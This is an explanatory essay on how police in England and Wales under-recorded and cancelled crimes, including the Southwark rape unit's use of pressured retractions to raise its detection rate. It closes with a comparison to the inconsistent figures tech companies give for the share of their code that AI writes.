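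Under the standard, police must record a crime against an identified victim if, on the balance of probability (more likely than not), what the victim describes amounts to a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, explains that the victim's belief that a crime has occurred is usually enough. Police must record the crime even if the victim cannot prove it, will not give a name or does not want to take it further. The roll-call instruction in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, to take no report from robbery victims who would not see the detectives, would have broken this rule.

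This standard is much lower than the one prosecutors need to meet to charge someone. In one case, a woman heard someone try her patio door at night and scrape the lock. The police told her it was only a suspicious act, because they could not know what the person had intended. HMIC said they should have recorded an attempted burglary, since the intruder's intention matters only when deciding on a charge. In New York and Washington, the same uncertainty about intention had made it easier to record burglaries as lesser offences.

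Because the threshold is low, the total will include some credible allegations that are untrue. Police can later cancel a crime record through a no-crime decision if verifiable information shows that the crime did not happen. For offences without an individual victim, such as drug possession, officers need evidence of every element of the offence before they record it.

The rules also leave out some real crimes. If a passer-by reports a street robbery and the police cannot find the victim, they log an incident but do not record a crime. If a burglar takes car keys from a house and then steals the car, the police record one crime if both belong to the same victim, but they record two if a gang assaults two people. Each force has a crime registrar who audits these decisions and makes the final decision.

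### Targets, audits and a survey of victims

The standard came in while the government was setting national targets for cutting crime. Forces therefore had to record crime more fully while showing that there was less of it. Many officers also saw the standard as needless bureaucracy that took away their discretion. HMIC admits that it was "a strong promoter of the target culture" in those years.

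The Crime Survey for England and Wales provides a check on the police figures. Since 1981, interviewers have asked people about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months, whether or not they told the police. The annual sample is about 35,000 households, so the national estimates are much more precise than the American survey's estimates for New York alone. The survey leaves out crimes against businesses and some other types of crime.

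The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates how much reported crime the police record by comparing police figures with a survey of victims. For the offences that both cover, it divides the number of crimes the police recorded by the number that victims said they had reported. If the police recorded every reported crime, the ratio would be 100 percent.

| Period | Police count as a share of reported crimes in the survey | Targets and outside checks |
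| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1998 | 50–62% | Older counting rules |
| From about 2004 to 2007–08 | About 90% | National targets; outside audits from 2003 to 2007 |
| 2011–12 and 2012–13 | 71% | No regular outside audits; national targets abolished in 2010 |
| 2013–14 | 81% | Parliamentary inquiry and national inspection |

The ratio is approximate, because the police count includes some crimes against businesses and children that the survey leaves out. But the ONS knew of no change in method that could explain the fall from 90 to 71 percent. It suggested that forces had gradually stopped following the standard, and HMIC agreed.

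Recording stayed near 90 percent while forces had both targets and audits, and worsened after the audits ended, so national targets alone do not explain when it worsened. It was still poor two years after the home secretary abolished the national targets, but local managers had kept setting their own, so officers were still under pressure. The sequence suggests that regular audits can keep recording steady even when targets give officers a reason to record less, though one country's experience is limited evidence.

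Between 2007–08 and 2012–13, police-recorded crime in the comparable categories fell 32 percent, while the survey showed a fall of 19 percent. If the police had kept recording the same share of reported crimes, their figures would also have fallen by about 19 percent. Worse recording therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in the police figures.

In 2013–14 the distortion reversed, and the police figures understated the fall in crime. The survey showed a fall of 14 percent, but the police figures showed only 2 percent because officers were recording more of the crimes people reported to them.

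### James Patrick and the loss of the quality mark

James Patrick joined London's Metropolitan Police in 2009 and became concerned when he found robberies logged as thefts, according to HuffPost's *Crime Statistics Manipulated, Shocked MPs Are Told, Police Fed Admits 'Serious Questions'*. He gave evidence to the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee in November 2013, while he was a serving constable awaiting disciplinary proceedings. A former detective chief superintendent from the same force and a former chief inspector from the West Midlands also gave evidence at the hearing (Public Administration Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013)).

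Some of what Patrick described involved solved crimes. In a later debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2014), an MP recalled his account of "nodding", in which offenders admitted to extra offences in return for a lesser charge and a lighter sentence. Jerome Skolnick had described much the same bargain among American burglars in the 1960s. The MP also described "skewing", in which forces moved resources from other work to the areas that performance indicators measured.

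In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, removed the police data's status as National Statistics. Its chairman, Andrew Dilnot, told the Public Administration Select Committee that the MPs' evidence was one of four reasons and that he did not know whether the Authority would have acted without it. The Authority had repeatedly raised concerns about the lack of audits since 2007–08. The Home Office had suggested that it and HMIC would take over the auditing, but Dilnot said this "simply has not happened" (*Oral evidence*, 2014).

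Dilnot also warned that data are at particular risk when an organisation collects them itself and others judge its performance by them. In June 2013 an ONS bulletin had still described the English recording system as widely recognised to be one of the best in the world. Jil Matheson, the National Statistician, defended parts of that description, saying that many countries had no recording standard or force registrars. She accepted that the question was whether forces followed the standard.

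The committee published its own report, "Caught red-handed", in April 2014. It found strong evidence that police were under-recording crime, particularly sexual offences, and said that numerical targets gave officers perverse incentives. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* quotes the committee's complaint about "the subordination of data integrity to target-chasing". The committee accepted that crime overall had been falling but thought under-recording might have exaggerated the decline in some areas and some categories of crime.

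Patrick said he had been forced to resign. The committee had "grave doubts" that the Metropolitan Police had treated him fairly and asked HMIC to investigate, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). His treatment may have affected how willing other officers were to give evidence when inspectors asked for it later that year.

The police figures had not regained the quality mark, now called accreditation, by March 2025. In *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), the Office for Statistics Regulation said that weak Home Office oversight posed a significant risk to the quality of the data. It would not reassess the figures until the Home Office and the ONS had dealt with this and other problems. The Scottish Police Authority noted in December 2024 that recording had improved significantly since 2014, so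 the missing mark does not mean the figures are as poor as they were then.

### From the first call to the crime record

HMIC inspected all 43 forces between December 2013 and August 2014. It asked each for its log of incidents over the 12 months to 31 October 2013 and, where the force had one, its list of crimes recorded directly by telephone. Altogether the inspectors reviewed 10,267 reports of crime.

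They sampled the incident logs by opening code, the label a call-handler gives an incident at the start. For example, someone might ring to report a burglary, and the police might later close the entry as a "suspicious incident". A sample of entries closed as crimes would have missed that burglary.

The auditors then listened to the calls, some of which lasted more than 45 minutes. They decided which crimes the police should have recorded under the counting rules and checked whether the police had recorded them. A second expert reviewed the results of each audit, and forces could challenge individual decisions.

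This method largely answers the Washington department's objection to relying on telephone operators' labels. The English auditors used such labels only to find calls worth checking. They did not assume the operator was right, since an officer could learn more at the scene and properly decide not to record a crime.

| How the report reached the police | Crimes the police should have recorded | Crimes they did record | Share recorded |
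| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call logged first as an incident | 6,081 | 4,922 | 81% |
| Directly to a crime-recording centre | 799 | 783 | 98% |
| Separate computer systems, mostly in specialist units | 912 | 500 | 55% |

The national estimate combines the first two routes, weighted for the mix of crimes and the size of forces. By this estimate, the police recorded 81 percent of the crimes reported to them, give or take 2 percentage points. Adding the 19 unrecorded crimes for every 81 recorded would have raised the official total by about 23 percent. HMIC calculated that the police were leaving out more than 800,000 reported crimes a year.

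Under-recording varied greatly by offence. Police failed to record 33 percent of violent crimes and 26 percent of sexual offences, but only 14 percent of criminal damage and 11 percent of burglaries. In a separate sample of 316 reports of rape, they had not recorded 37.

The true national figure was probably higher than 19 percent. The specialist units in the last row of the table handled many referrals from doctors and social workers about children and vulnerable adults. In one case, social services told the police that a father had hit his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon and bruised him. Social services took steps to protect the boy, but the police recorded no crime. Inspectors also found unrecorded crimes in the email inboxes of units that protect vulnerable people, where staff had overlooked them.

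Some reports left no record for auditors to check. HMIC learned of one only because an inspector happened to be at a police station counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, £40 and a mobile phone. The clerk told her that the police would not record a crime without the phone's serial number, which the rules do not require. Auditors who match calls to crime records cannot find cases like hers, or like those of the victims who went to the front desk in the 81st Precinct.

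The high rate at the crime-recording centres is encouraging but hard to interpret. Their staff recorded crimes every day and knew the rules well, and they usually worked from the victim's account without waiting for an officer to visit. But call-handlers mostly sent them less serious crimes that were easy to handle by telephone. The centres might have done worse with the disputed assaults that patrol officers had to deal with.

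Forces also differed widely. West Midlands recorded 328 of the 332 crimes in its incident sample, while Greater Manchester recorded 265 of 388. Public Sector Executive's *Police fail to record 800,000 offences a year* (2014) reports that Avon and Somerset, Dyfed-Powys, Northumbria and West Yorkshire each failed to record more than 30 percent of crimes overall. HMIC warned that its samples were too small for precise comparisons between forces. But the gap between West Midlands and Greater Manchester is unlikely to be due to chance, and West Midlands' result shows that a large urban force could follow the rules.

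### Why the crimes were missing

HMIC examined the 1,159 crimes that police had logged as incidents but never recorded. It blamed about half of the failures on inadequate supervision, where the log described a crime but gave no reason, or a poor one, for not recording it. Another 21 percent came from ignorance of the counting rules.

In more than a quarter of the cases, the police and the victim had lost touch, one of them had given up, or the police had wrongly disbelieved the victim. In one case, a 90-year-old woman reported that someone had stolen her handbag from her house, which had a broken front door. The officer described her as a bit confused and recorded no crime, although nobody found the handbag or any evidence that she was mistaken.

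Poor training made such errors more likely. Only nine forces trained all their staff well in crime recording, 26 trained only their specialist recording staff, and eight trained nobody. Front-line officers in the other 34 forces had no basic training in the rules, although HMIC thought they needed to know only a few of them.

These categories identify which safeguard failed but reveal little about anyone's motive. A sergeant who wanted fewer robberies in the figures and one who was too busy to check the log would both leave a robbery with no crime record and no explanation. HMIC would have blamed inadequate supervision in both cases.

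### Testing the charge of fiddling

HMIC looked for deliberate manipulation and said it found relatively little hard evidence. It wrote to 20 people whose submissions to the parliamentary committee suggested direct knowledge of improper pressure. One gave an interview and another sent a letter, but neither provided anything to support the allegations. A former Metropolitan Police officer also described serious malpractice in an interview but produced no evidence for it.

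The inspectors were also reassured that 96 percent of recorded crimes were in the right category. That is good evidence against widespread downgrading of the kind alleged in New York, but it doesn't explain why other crimes went unrecorded. An officer who wants a lower total doesn't need to mislabel a crime if it is easier not to record it. Of every 100 crimes that people reported, the police left out 19 and put about three in the wrong category.

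Inspectors found signs of manipulation in a few forces. In one, an assistant chief constable emailed all staff to say that the numbers of burglaries, robberies and similar crimes were too high. He told them to investigate these reports first and record them afterwards, which reverses the order the standard requires. In another, middle managers competed over crime figures, and officers felt pressure to stay within targets. Elsewhere, an investigator changed a robbery to an assault on the ground that the victim's shoes had probably fallen off. The attacker had punched and kicked the young woman and taken her new trainers and house keys.

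HMIC also surveyed police officers and staff online and received more than 17,000 replies, about 8,600 of them from people who made decisions about recording crime. *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, HMIC's press release for the inspection, states that 39 percent of this group reported that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. According to the full report, about a fifth had experienced pressure not to record a crime in the previous six months. The 39 percent figure probably includes older experiences, since the survey also asked about earlier years.

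These percentages are weak evidence of how common the pressure was across the police service. Only 8 percent of the workforce replied, people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and nobody could rule out duplicate answers. Some respondents meant the pressure of a heavy workload, which can lead an officer to skip a report for reasons unrelated to the crime figures. But more than 3,000 people reported pressure, most often from supervisors or senior managers, and several forces admitted the problem when HMIC showed them the results.

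The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog* fairly summarised the conclusion, saying that inspectors had found no evidence of a systematic attempt to hide the scale of crime. Public Sector Executive went too far in writing that the inquiry had rejected claims of pressure to manipulate figures. Jeff Farrar, the chief constable who led on crime recording nationally, himself mentioned pressure from "workload and target culture" in his response, published by the NPCC as *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014).

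The pattern of errors is a better test than the search for witnesses. If officers had simply misunderstood the rules, they should sometimes have recorded crimes they ought to have left out, but HMIC found little sign of this. Nearly all the errors lowered the total, much as most errors in valuing thefts in Washington had made crime look less serious. Honest confusion therefore does not fully explain the errors, although busy officers would also err in this direction because recording a crime takes more work than closing an incident.

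Burglary was a priority for forces trying to cut crime, yet they recorded 89 percent of reported burglaries and only 67 percent of reported violent crimes. If targets had been the main cause of under-recording, one might expect the opposite. Burglary victims often need a police record for an insurance claim, so they have more reason to insist on one. Violence may also involve people who know each other and give conflicting accounts, which makes it easier for an officer to decide that no crime happened.

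The sudden improvement in 2013–14 is harder to explain if ignorance was the main cause. The recorded share rose from 71 to 81 percent in a year, before HMIC had recommended a national training course. Many officers must already have known enough to record more crimes once senior officers, MPs and inspectors were paying attention.

HMIC's evidence shows that some managers deliberately kept crimes out of the figures and that many others tolerated errors that happened to make their forces look better. HMIC was right that it does not show a national scheme to falsify the figures. The inspectors could not estimate how many of the 800,000 missing crimes were left out deliberately and how many through tolerated errors. In their interim report, they had gone further and written that it was hard to believe none of the failures came from "discreditable or unethical behaviour".

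### Better recording that looks like more crime

HMIC kept inspecting crime recording after 2014, and forces could improve a great deal. West Yorkshire was among the worst in the first inspection, but the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* later named it, alongside Kent, as a force that had maintained high standards in recent years. Recording got worse in other forces. Sussex recorded 94.6 percent of reported crimes in 2016 but 85.6 percent in the 2021–22 inspections, and Devon and Cornwall fell from 93.4 percent in 2017 to 84 percent.

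Such swings make police figures a poor guide to trends. A force that raised its recording of violent crime from the 2014 average of 67 percent to 95 percent would report 42 percent more violence even if the number of violent crimes stayed the same. If recording in Sussex fell by as much for every type of offence as it did overall, the force would report about 10 percent less crime even if victims experienced just as much.

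The household survey helps to tell a real change in crime from a change in recording. In May 2024, however, it also lacked accreditation because of concerns about its quality, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics*.

### The 2023 rule: one crime per report

In June 2023 the Home Office changed how many crimes police count when a victim reports several at once. Most forces had previously recorded up to two, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Home Office Counting Rules Briefing* (2024). Under the new "principal crime" rule they record only the most serious. If a woman reports that her former partner assaulted her and smashed her phone, her report now adds one crime to the total instead of two.

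The government wanted to reduce paperwork, and a police productivity review had recommended the change. In an answer to Parliament in April 2023, the policing minister, Chris Philp, described it as a return to an earlier approach (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2023). The rule applies to crimes by the same offender that the victim reports at the same time. Philp said that police would still have to log the details of the other offences and that the household survey would not be affected.

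The new rule resembles the American practice of counting only the most serious offence in an incident. The Home Office announced the rule and applied it to every force, unlike a precinct commander who quietly merges three thefts into one. People who use the figures can therefore know when the definition changed and allow for it, but the fall in recorded crime can still mislead anyone who does not know about the change.

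Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner for England and Wales, had raised this concern with Philp in February 2023. In her *Letter to Policing Minister Chris Philp* (2024), she warned that the rule would have the effect of "falsely deflating the domestic abuse figures". She also objected that the government had not properly consulted domestic abuse organisations or front-line officers. Victims of domestic abuse may report several offences by the same person at once, so recording only one can hide much of what happened to them.

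Jacques (2024), in *'Distorted police statistics' downplay domestic abuse reports, says Commissioner*, reported that figures published in January 2024 showed 10 percent fewer recorded domestic abuse crimes. Jacobs blamed the principal crime rule and a related change under which police recorded fewer threatening or abusive messages. This is arithmetically plausible. If one report in nine had previously produced a second crime, every nine reports would have added ten crimes to the total. Under the new rule they would add nine, a fall of 10 percent with no change in abuse or in victims' willingness to report it. The share of reports producing a second crime would have to be higher if the figures included months before the rule changed, and the calculation cannot rule out a real fall.

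The change could also slightly improve a force's accuracy rate, which is the number of crimes it recorded divided by the number the rules required it to record. If a victim reports two offences and the force records only the more serious one, its rate is 50 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one. In 2014, failures to record additional crimes made up about a tenth of the errors in the incident sample. If none of these had counted as errors, the recorded share in that sample would have risen from 81 percent to at most about 82.5 percent. The real effect would have been smaller, because some of those crimes had a separate victim and would still count.

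To compare crime before and after June 2023, statisticians would need to apply one rule to both periods. They could recount the older reports, keeping only the principal crime in each, or recount the newer ones, including the extra offences that police still log. Recounting the older reports is likely to be more reliable, because supervisors have less reason to check how carefully officers log offences that no longer count.

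## Southwark: a detection rate raised by cancelling rape allegations

Police in England and Wales can raise their detection rate by leaving crimes unrecorded or by cancelling recorded ones with no-crime decisions. In 2008 and 2009, a specialist unit of London's Metropolitan Police used no-crime decisions to raise its rate, by persuading people who had reported rapes to retract their allegations.

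### A local procedure for retractions

The Metropolitan Police investigated rape and other serious sexual offences through units called Sapphire. In February 2013 the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), which then investigated serious complaints against the police, published its findings on the Sapphire unit in the south London borough of Southwark. The findings covered July 2008 to September 2009. The IPCC had already investigated the unit four times.

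The unit was overstretched and performing poorly. Officers of all ranks, often unfamiliar with sexual offence work, felt under pressure to meet targets, according to extracts from the findings in the statisticians' magazine Significance. The targets included one for detecting crimes. The unit adopted its own procedure, under which officers encouraged victims to retract their allegations. Senior managers in the unit had approved this, although it broke the force's procedure for investigating rape, according to *Sarah Simcock acts for IPCC in directed police disciplinary hearing* (2013), a notice from Serjeants' Inn Chambers, the barristers' chambers that acted for the IPCC. The IPCC found that the retractions led to more no-crime decisions, which raised the unit's detection rate.

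Southwark is unusual because managers endorsed the practice itself. In Brooklyn's 81st Precinct and in Washington, investigators found heavy pressure from above but no order from the top to misclassify crimes. Southwark's managers may have told themselves that the practice spared a busy unit from cases with little chance of a conviction, but it also helped them meet their target.

A retraction is useful to such a unit because it resembles the evidence that the rules require for a cancellation. The police may be right to cancel a crime if the victim says it never happened, but a victim who gives up because she is frightened, or because officers plainly doubt her, has not said that. The Home Office's *Crime recording rules for frontline officers and staff* (2025) have a separate outcome for cases where the suspect is known but the victim does not support police action. Under that outcome, the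 crime stays in the total even though the police charge nobody. A retraction obtained under pressure removes the crime from the total and leaves a file that appears to be in order.

### The same ten detections

Suppose a unit has recorded 100 rapes and solved 10 of them, a detection rate of 10 percent. If it then cancels 40 of the unsolved cases, it has still solved 10, but out of 60 recorded rapes, so the rate rises to 16.7 percent. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative, not Southwark's.

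| Unsolved crimes cancelled | Solved | Still recorded | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 10 | 60 | 16.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 25% |

To reach 16.7 percent without cancelling any cases, detectives would have to solve nearly 17 of the 100, two-thirds more than before. Each cancellation also raises the rate by more than the previous one. The first 20 add 2.5 percentage points, the next 20 add 4.2, and the 20 after that add 8.3.

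Some of the rise may be legitimate. If 10 of the 40 cancelled reports were mistaken, the correct rate would be 10 out of 90, or 11.1 percent. The remaining 5.6 points of the rise would come from removing crimes that should have stayed on record. The published rate does not show this split, so someone has to read the cancelled files to find it.

This police case resembles a comprehension indicator more closely than the others do. Such an indicator would rise in the same way if a developer removed components that nobody understood from its list.

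A detection target also affects which victims come under pressure. Cancelling a case that police expect to solve would lower the rate, so a unit gains most by cancelling cases that look hard to prove. In rape investigations, these may include cases where the victim was drunk, knew the attacker or cannot remember every detail.

### The report made in November 2008

In November 2008 a woman reported a rape at Walworth police station. A detective sergeant in the Southwark unit said that she had consented, and nobody investigated, according to The Independent's *Police failed to investigate alleged rapist*. Just over two years later, the man she had named killed his two children, aged 10 and 8. The IPCC found that the unit had pressured the woman to drop her allegation, according to Channel 4 News' *Sapphire sex crime unit guilty of ‘shocking’ failings* (2013).

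News reports said this case led to the wider inquiry, but the IPCC said it had acted because of its four earlier investigations. The IPCC published its findings on the woman's case, the fifth investigation, at the same time as its findings on the unit.

The IPCC directed the force to bring gross misconduct proceedings against the sergeant. He allegedly suppressed the report because he thought the case would fail and damage the unit's detection figures, and told another officer not to record or investigate it. Serjeants' Inn Chambers reported in August 2013 that a disciplinary panel had found these allegations unproven after a five-day hearing. The panel found him guilty of the lesser charge of misconduct for failing to review the log that described the allegation, and gave him a written warning.

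The police therefore failed to investigate a reported rape, but the panel did not accept that the detection target was the reason. Nobody can know whether an investigation would have saved the children, since it might not have led to a charge. The IPCC's finding on how the unit generally worked is better evidence about the target, because it did not depend on the case against one sergeant.

### What the Metropolitan Police changed

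The Metropolitan Police welcomed the IPCC's findings. In a statement carried by ITV News' *Met quizzed on rape failings* (2013), the force said it had long acknowledged that its earlier investigation of rape was below standard, and that it had since made substantial changes. According to Channel 4 News, the IPCC found that some officers who should have been investigated for gross misconduct were promoted instead. A senior officer told the London Assembly that he did not know where the officers involved were now working.

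The force disbanded the Southwark unit and put Sapphire under central command. In April 2013 it announced that Sapphire would merge with its child protection unit, with an extra 100 officers to tackle exploitation (Boykova, 2013, *MPS reorganises Sapphire unit*). Central command made it harder for managers in one borough to adopt their own procedure, and more officers might ease the workload. But neither change determines who may cancel a crime, or on what evidence. A central unit judged by its detection rate would still gain from cancelling unsolved cases.

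### When a cancellation is right

Police need a way to cancel recorded crimes. HMIC gives the example of a driver who reports a car stolen, then remembers parking it elsewhere. If the record stayed, the total would include a theft that never happened, and the detection rate would be too low because no detective could solve it. Police may also cancel duplicate records and crimes recorded in error, such as a road collision entered as criminal damage. They can transfer a crime to the force where it took place, and cancel some less serious assaults if there is clear evidence of self-defence.

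The most disputed ground for cancelling is "additional verifiable information" that no crime took place. The information must be new and the police must be able to check it. CCTV footage could qualify if it shows that an alleged assault did not happen. But if officers investigate and remain unsure, the crime must stay on record.

In one case HMIC reviewed, a 13-year-old reported that an 18-year-old had raped her. The police investigated fully but found no witnesses or evidence to prove it. The notes suggested that officers did not believe her, and the police cancelled the crime. HMIC said it should have stayed on record because the police had found nothing to show that the rape did not happen. In another case, officers assumed that a woman had consented because she took off some clothing when the man told her to, although she said she had been unwilling. The force crime registrar, who was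 supposed to catch such errors, agreed with the officers.

The rules therefore make it easier to record a crime than to cancel one. Rape cases often have little evidence either way beyond what two people say, so many reports will stay on record as unsolved even when detectives do everything properly. An honest unit may then have a low detection rate. A manager who treats that rate as a measure of effort gives officers a strong reason to look for retractions.

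### The national audit of no-crime decisions

The 2014 inspection that found 19 percent of reported crimes unrecorded also examined crimes that police had recorded and then cancelled. HMIC reviewed 3,246 of these "no-crime" decisions from all 43 forces and judged 664, about a fifth, to be wrong.

| Offence | No-crime decisions reviewed | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | 1,362 | 256 | 19% |
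| Robbery | 807 | 188 | 23% |
| Rape | 1,077 | 220 | 20% |
| All three | 3,246 | 664 | 20% |

Police cancelled 7.3 percent of recorded rapes, compared with 3.1 percent of all recorded crimes, though they were no more likely to be wrong when they cancelled a rape than when they cancelled other crimes. Out of every 1,000 recorded rapes, they would have cancelled 73, about 15 of them wrongly.

Errors on that scale would barely change a national detection rate. If police had solved 100 of those 1,000 rapes, the 15 wrongful cancellations would raise the rate from 10.6 to 10.8 percent. HMIC also warned that its sample of no-crime decisions was indicative rather than representative, so the audit is poor evidence that forces were inflating their detection rates nationally. Each wrong decision could still end an investigation that should have continued. A single unit can distort its own figures much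 more if it cancels a large share of its cases.

Accuracy varied widely between forces. Staffordshire got all 88 of its decisions right and Gwent got all 63 right, while Hampshire got 49 of 88 wrong. The Metropolitan Police got 21 of 90 wrong, slightly worse than average. For rape alone, the best forces made no errors and the worst got more than 40% of their decisions wrong. The most accurate forces left these decisions to a small group of independent experts. In the least accurate forces, the people deciding were not independent of the investigation and did not know the rules well.

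Victims could not challenge a decision they had not heard about. In more than 800 of the cases, including about a fifth of those involving rape, HMIC found no evidence that the police had told the victim. Some victims may have believed that detectives were still looking for their attacker.

The audit could not show why officers had wrongly cancelled crimes. It could also miss some of the worst cases, in which an officer had pressed a victim to sign a retraction. An auditor who reads the signed retraction in the file may reasonably conclude that the cancellation was correct, and would need to speak to the victim to learn about the pressure. HMIC also did not look for non-crimes that police had left in the figures, so its results do not show whether those errors offset some of the wrongful cancellations.

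### Cancellations since 2014

HMIC recommended that only trained people independent of the investigation should make no-crime decisions, and that only the force crime registrar should cancel a recorded rape. The Home Office rules that took effect in April 2025 include both safeguards, although the second applies only when police cancel a rape because compelling new information shows that it did not happen. The registrar should not need anyone else's approval. Police must also tell the victim before they remove the crime from the figures, and record that they have done so. In Southwark, these rules would have taken the decision away from the unit that benefited from it. An officer could still have pressed for a retraction, but the victim would have had a chance to object before police cancelled her case.

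Officers were still wrongly cancelling reports of rape, other sexual offences, violence and robbery after the first inspection, according to BBC News' *UK police forces wrongly cancelled reports of serious crimes*, which examined inspections from 2016 to 2020. Inspectors judged that Hampshire's force had wrongly cancelled 3 of 19 rapes and 9 of 17 other sexual offences, the Isle of Wight County Press reported. The force replied that it had corrected five of the sexual offences before the inspection. Its share of wrong decisions on rape, violence and robbery, the three offences in the 2014 audit, had fallen from 56 percent to about 20 percent, though the later sample contained only 56 cases.

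The inspectorate, HMICFRS, sampled cancelled rape records again between 2021 and 2025 to advise individual forces, but its August 2025 report, *How effectively do the police record crime?*, gives no national error rate for them.

The report does describe another way that a rape can be left out of the detection rate's denominator. In 2015 the Home Office introduced the category N100 for reports of rape that the police have not confirmed as crimes, for example because they cannot trace the victim. An N100 is not a recorded crime, so a unit could improve its detection rate by using the label for reports it does not expect to solve. In the 2021–25 inspections, forces failed to record 132 of the 1,892 rapes they should have recorded as crimes, and they wrongly filed 64 of those 132 as N100s.

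Confusion is at least as likely an explanation as gaming. Forces also recorded some rapes as crimes when they should have used the N100 label, an error that would tend to lower their detection rates. In most of the cases they wrongly labelled N100, forces had still done some investigation and taken some steps to protect the victim.

The Home Office also publishes data on cancelled and transferred crimes in *Police recorded crime*, with records from April 2015 onwards. Such data can help outsiders check whether a rise in the detection rate coincided with more cancellations. They would still need to examine individual cases to find out whether the cancellations were justified.

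## The share of code written by AI: one company, several figures

A detection rate depends on which reports the police count as crimes. A comprehension indicator would similarly depend on which code counts as AI-built, and developers have not agreed on how to decide that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented example. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its executives, engineers and publications put AI's share of its code at between 70 percent and "pretty much 100%", while an outside group estimated about 50 percent. Claude's share grew over this period, but some of these figures describe the same few months and differ mainly in what they count.

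### Fifty percent or ninety

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told an interviewer, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Several news articles left out that qualification.

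Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* about seven months after the prediction. The group estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across the company, meaning lines added to a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent by this measure. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away, the company's share was probably closer to 90 percent than 50.

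Both figures could be right. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines of code in a week, 500 of them written by AI, and also run 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all written by AI. AI then wrote 50 percent of the merged code and 90 percent of all the code.

Redwood Research also had to decide what to count. It left out text that AI systems generate as training data, because that is not software in the usual sense. It included code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, as long as it was the sort of thing a person might have written. These choices are sensible, but other reasonable choices could give a different number. The 50 percent estimate also relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders cannot check it. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish a figure in a formal document and explain exactly how it measured the share.

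*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives a figure of more than 80 percent for May. According to a footnote, this is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, while the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research drew nearly the same distinction in 2025, when the gap between the two measures was much wider.

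The company calls its lower figure conservative because its attribution software misses some of Claude's work and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generate automatically. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, people wrote 10 and such programs generated 10. Claude's share would be 80 percent of all merged lines, but about 89 percent if the company excluded the automatically generated ones. Neither figure counts throwaway scripts. Anthropic does not say how many lines are automatically generated, so readers cannot make this correction.

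Two of the company's figures from January 2026 are harder to reconcile. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). A company spokesperson told the same reporter that the figure was between 70 and 90 percent. Cherny had not edited code by hand for two months, and may have generalised from colleagues who worked the same way.

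Anthropic's *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, a post announcing new statistics for customers, also gives the range of 70 to 90 percent, which it applies to code written "with Claude Code assistance". That wording could cover a file in which Claude corrected one function, whereas the June report describes code that Claude "authored". Readers who see both this range and the figure of more than 80 percent may take them for the same measurement.

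Such differences easily disappear in later accounts. The Decoder put "over 90" percent in its headline about the June report, although its article gave the measured figure of more than 80 percent. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report attributed a "large majority" of merged production code to Claude, which gives no number to compare with May's.

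### Characters, tokens and users

Google published a formula for its figure, which makes it easier to examine. In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI was completing 50 percent of code characters. They calculated this as follows:

AI share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The denominator leaves out pasted text. If an engineer accepts 500 characters from the AI, types 500 and pastes 1,000 from another file, the formula gives 50 percent, although the AI supplied only a quarter of what went into the file. Google had a reasonable case for this, since moving old code is not really writing. But an engineer may also paste code from a chatbot, and the formula leaves out that AI-written code too. It also doesn't account for AI text that an engineer accepts and later deletes.

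Google has since announced higher figures without publishing a formula for them. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai put the share of new code generated by AI at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall and 25 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure is half of what Chandra and Tabachnyk reported for that year, and the two almost certainly measure different things. Pasted text could explain the gap if it made up half of all new characters, but so could several other differences in method.

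Pichai described the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to IT Brief UK. Approval shows that an engineer let the code through, but not how much the engineer changed or whether they could explain how it works.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the spring of 2026 that AI was writing about 80 percent of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), this could mean that AI writes 80 percent of the lines engineers commit, or that it plays some part, perhaps a small one, in 80 percent of the coding work. Brockman also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which, according to The Next Web, fits the second meaning better.

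OpenAI has also described AI's role in other units. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that users of Codex, the company's coding tool, wrote almost all new code there, according to techyes' *Sam altman almost all new code written at openai today*. His statement describes who wrote the code, so it would be true even if those users typed most of it by hand.

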